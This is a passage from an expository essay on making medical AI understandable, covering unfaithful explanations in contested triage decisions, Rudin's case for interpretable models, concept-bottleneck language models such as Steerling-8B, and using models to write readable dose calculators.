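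An unfaithful reason can be worse than none for someone who wants to contest a decision. Suppose triage software gives a patient low priority, and the hospital says this was because his fever was mild. He proves that the nurse entered the wrong temperature, but correcting it doesn't change his rating because the software had relied on his age.

Researchers could measure this by adapting the comparison of faithful and unfaithful explanations suggested earlier for doctors. They would give two groups decisions that contain known mistakes, one group with faithful explanations and the other with unfaithful ones, and count how many decisions each group gets reversed. If the groups did equally well, a checkable justification would be enough for appeals, though not for accident investigations.

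### Can anyone build an understandable language model?

Rudin's best examples are short rules and scores for structured data, such as a patient's age and test results. Nobody has a short list of rules that can answer any medical question in prose or write a working program. But part of the work may not need a language model. Choosing an antibiotic for mild pneumonia depends largely on a guideline, a few measurements and the patient's allergies. If ordinary rules did as well as the assistant on that choice, Rudin's proposed ban would apply to using the assistant for it. A language model could still find the allergy in the letter and draft the note to the patient.

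Researchers are also trying to make the language models themselves understandable. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) reviews designs in which the model computes its output using parts that people can interpret, so changing those parts changes the output. In one design, the concept bottleneck, the model first estimates concepts that people can name, such as "drug allergy", and must base its output on those concepts alone. A fixed list of concepts usually leaves out something useful, which lowers accuracy. Many designs therefore add a side channel for unlabelled information, which makes the explanation less complete.

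Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe the most ambitious recent attempt, Steerling-8B from the company Guide Labs. They built a library of more than 33,000 concepts and used it to label over a trillion tokens of text. The model's last stage calculates the score of each possible token as a sum:

score = contributions of labelled concepts + contribution of everything else

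The sum is exact, unlike the approximate reconstruction from a sparse autoencoder. The model can also trace an output to parts of the prompt and to training data. Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of open models of similar size, each of which took roughly 2 to 16 times as much computation to train. In the company's experiments, the penalty for adding concepts didn't grow with scale, and larger models relied more on labelled concepts.

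These results weaken the claim that language models must be opaque to work well. But the concept stage comes after the main network, so the sum could show that "drug allergy" added almost nothing to the score for doxycycline without showing why the network gave the concept so little weight. *Gated Concept Adapters* (2026) addresses part of this problem by placing concept stages at several layers. The model learns those concepts itself, though, so people still have to work out what they mean.

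Changing a model's concepts also doesn't guarantee a useful repair. In the study by Basu and colleagues described earlier, suppressing Steerling-8B's hazard concepts corrected fewer missed hazards than suppressing random ones. Steerling-8B is a small model, and a hospital would have to compare it with the much stronger closed models it could buy instead. Rudin's ban would not yet exclude those models from open-ended advice, because no understandable model performs as well.

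The problem is easier to avoid in programming, because people can understand a program even if they don't understand the model that wrote it. Instead of asking a language model for every dose, a hospital could have it write a dose calculator once. Pharmacists could read the formulas, programmers could test the limits, and the calculator would give the same answer for the same inputs until someone changed it. Rudin similarly accepts that opaque models can help people discover patterns as they work toward an understandable model. The method works only for tasks that people can reduce to code short enough to read, which includes many dose calculations but not a conversation with a frightened patient.
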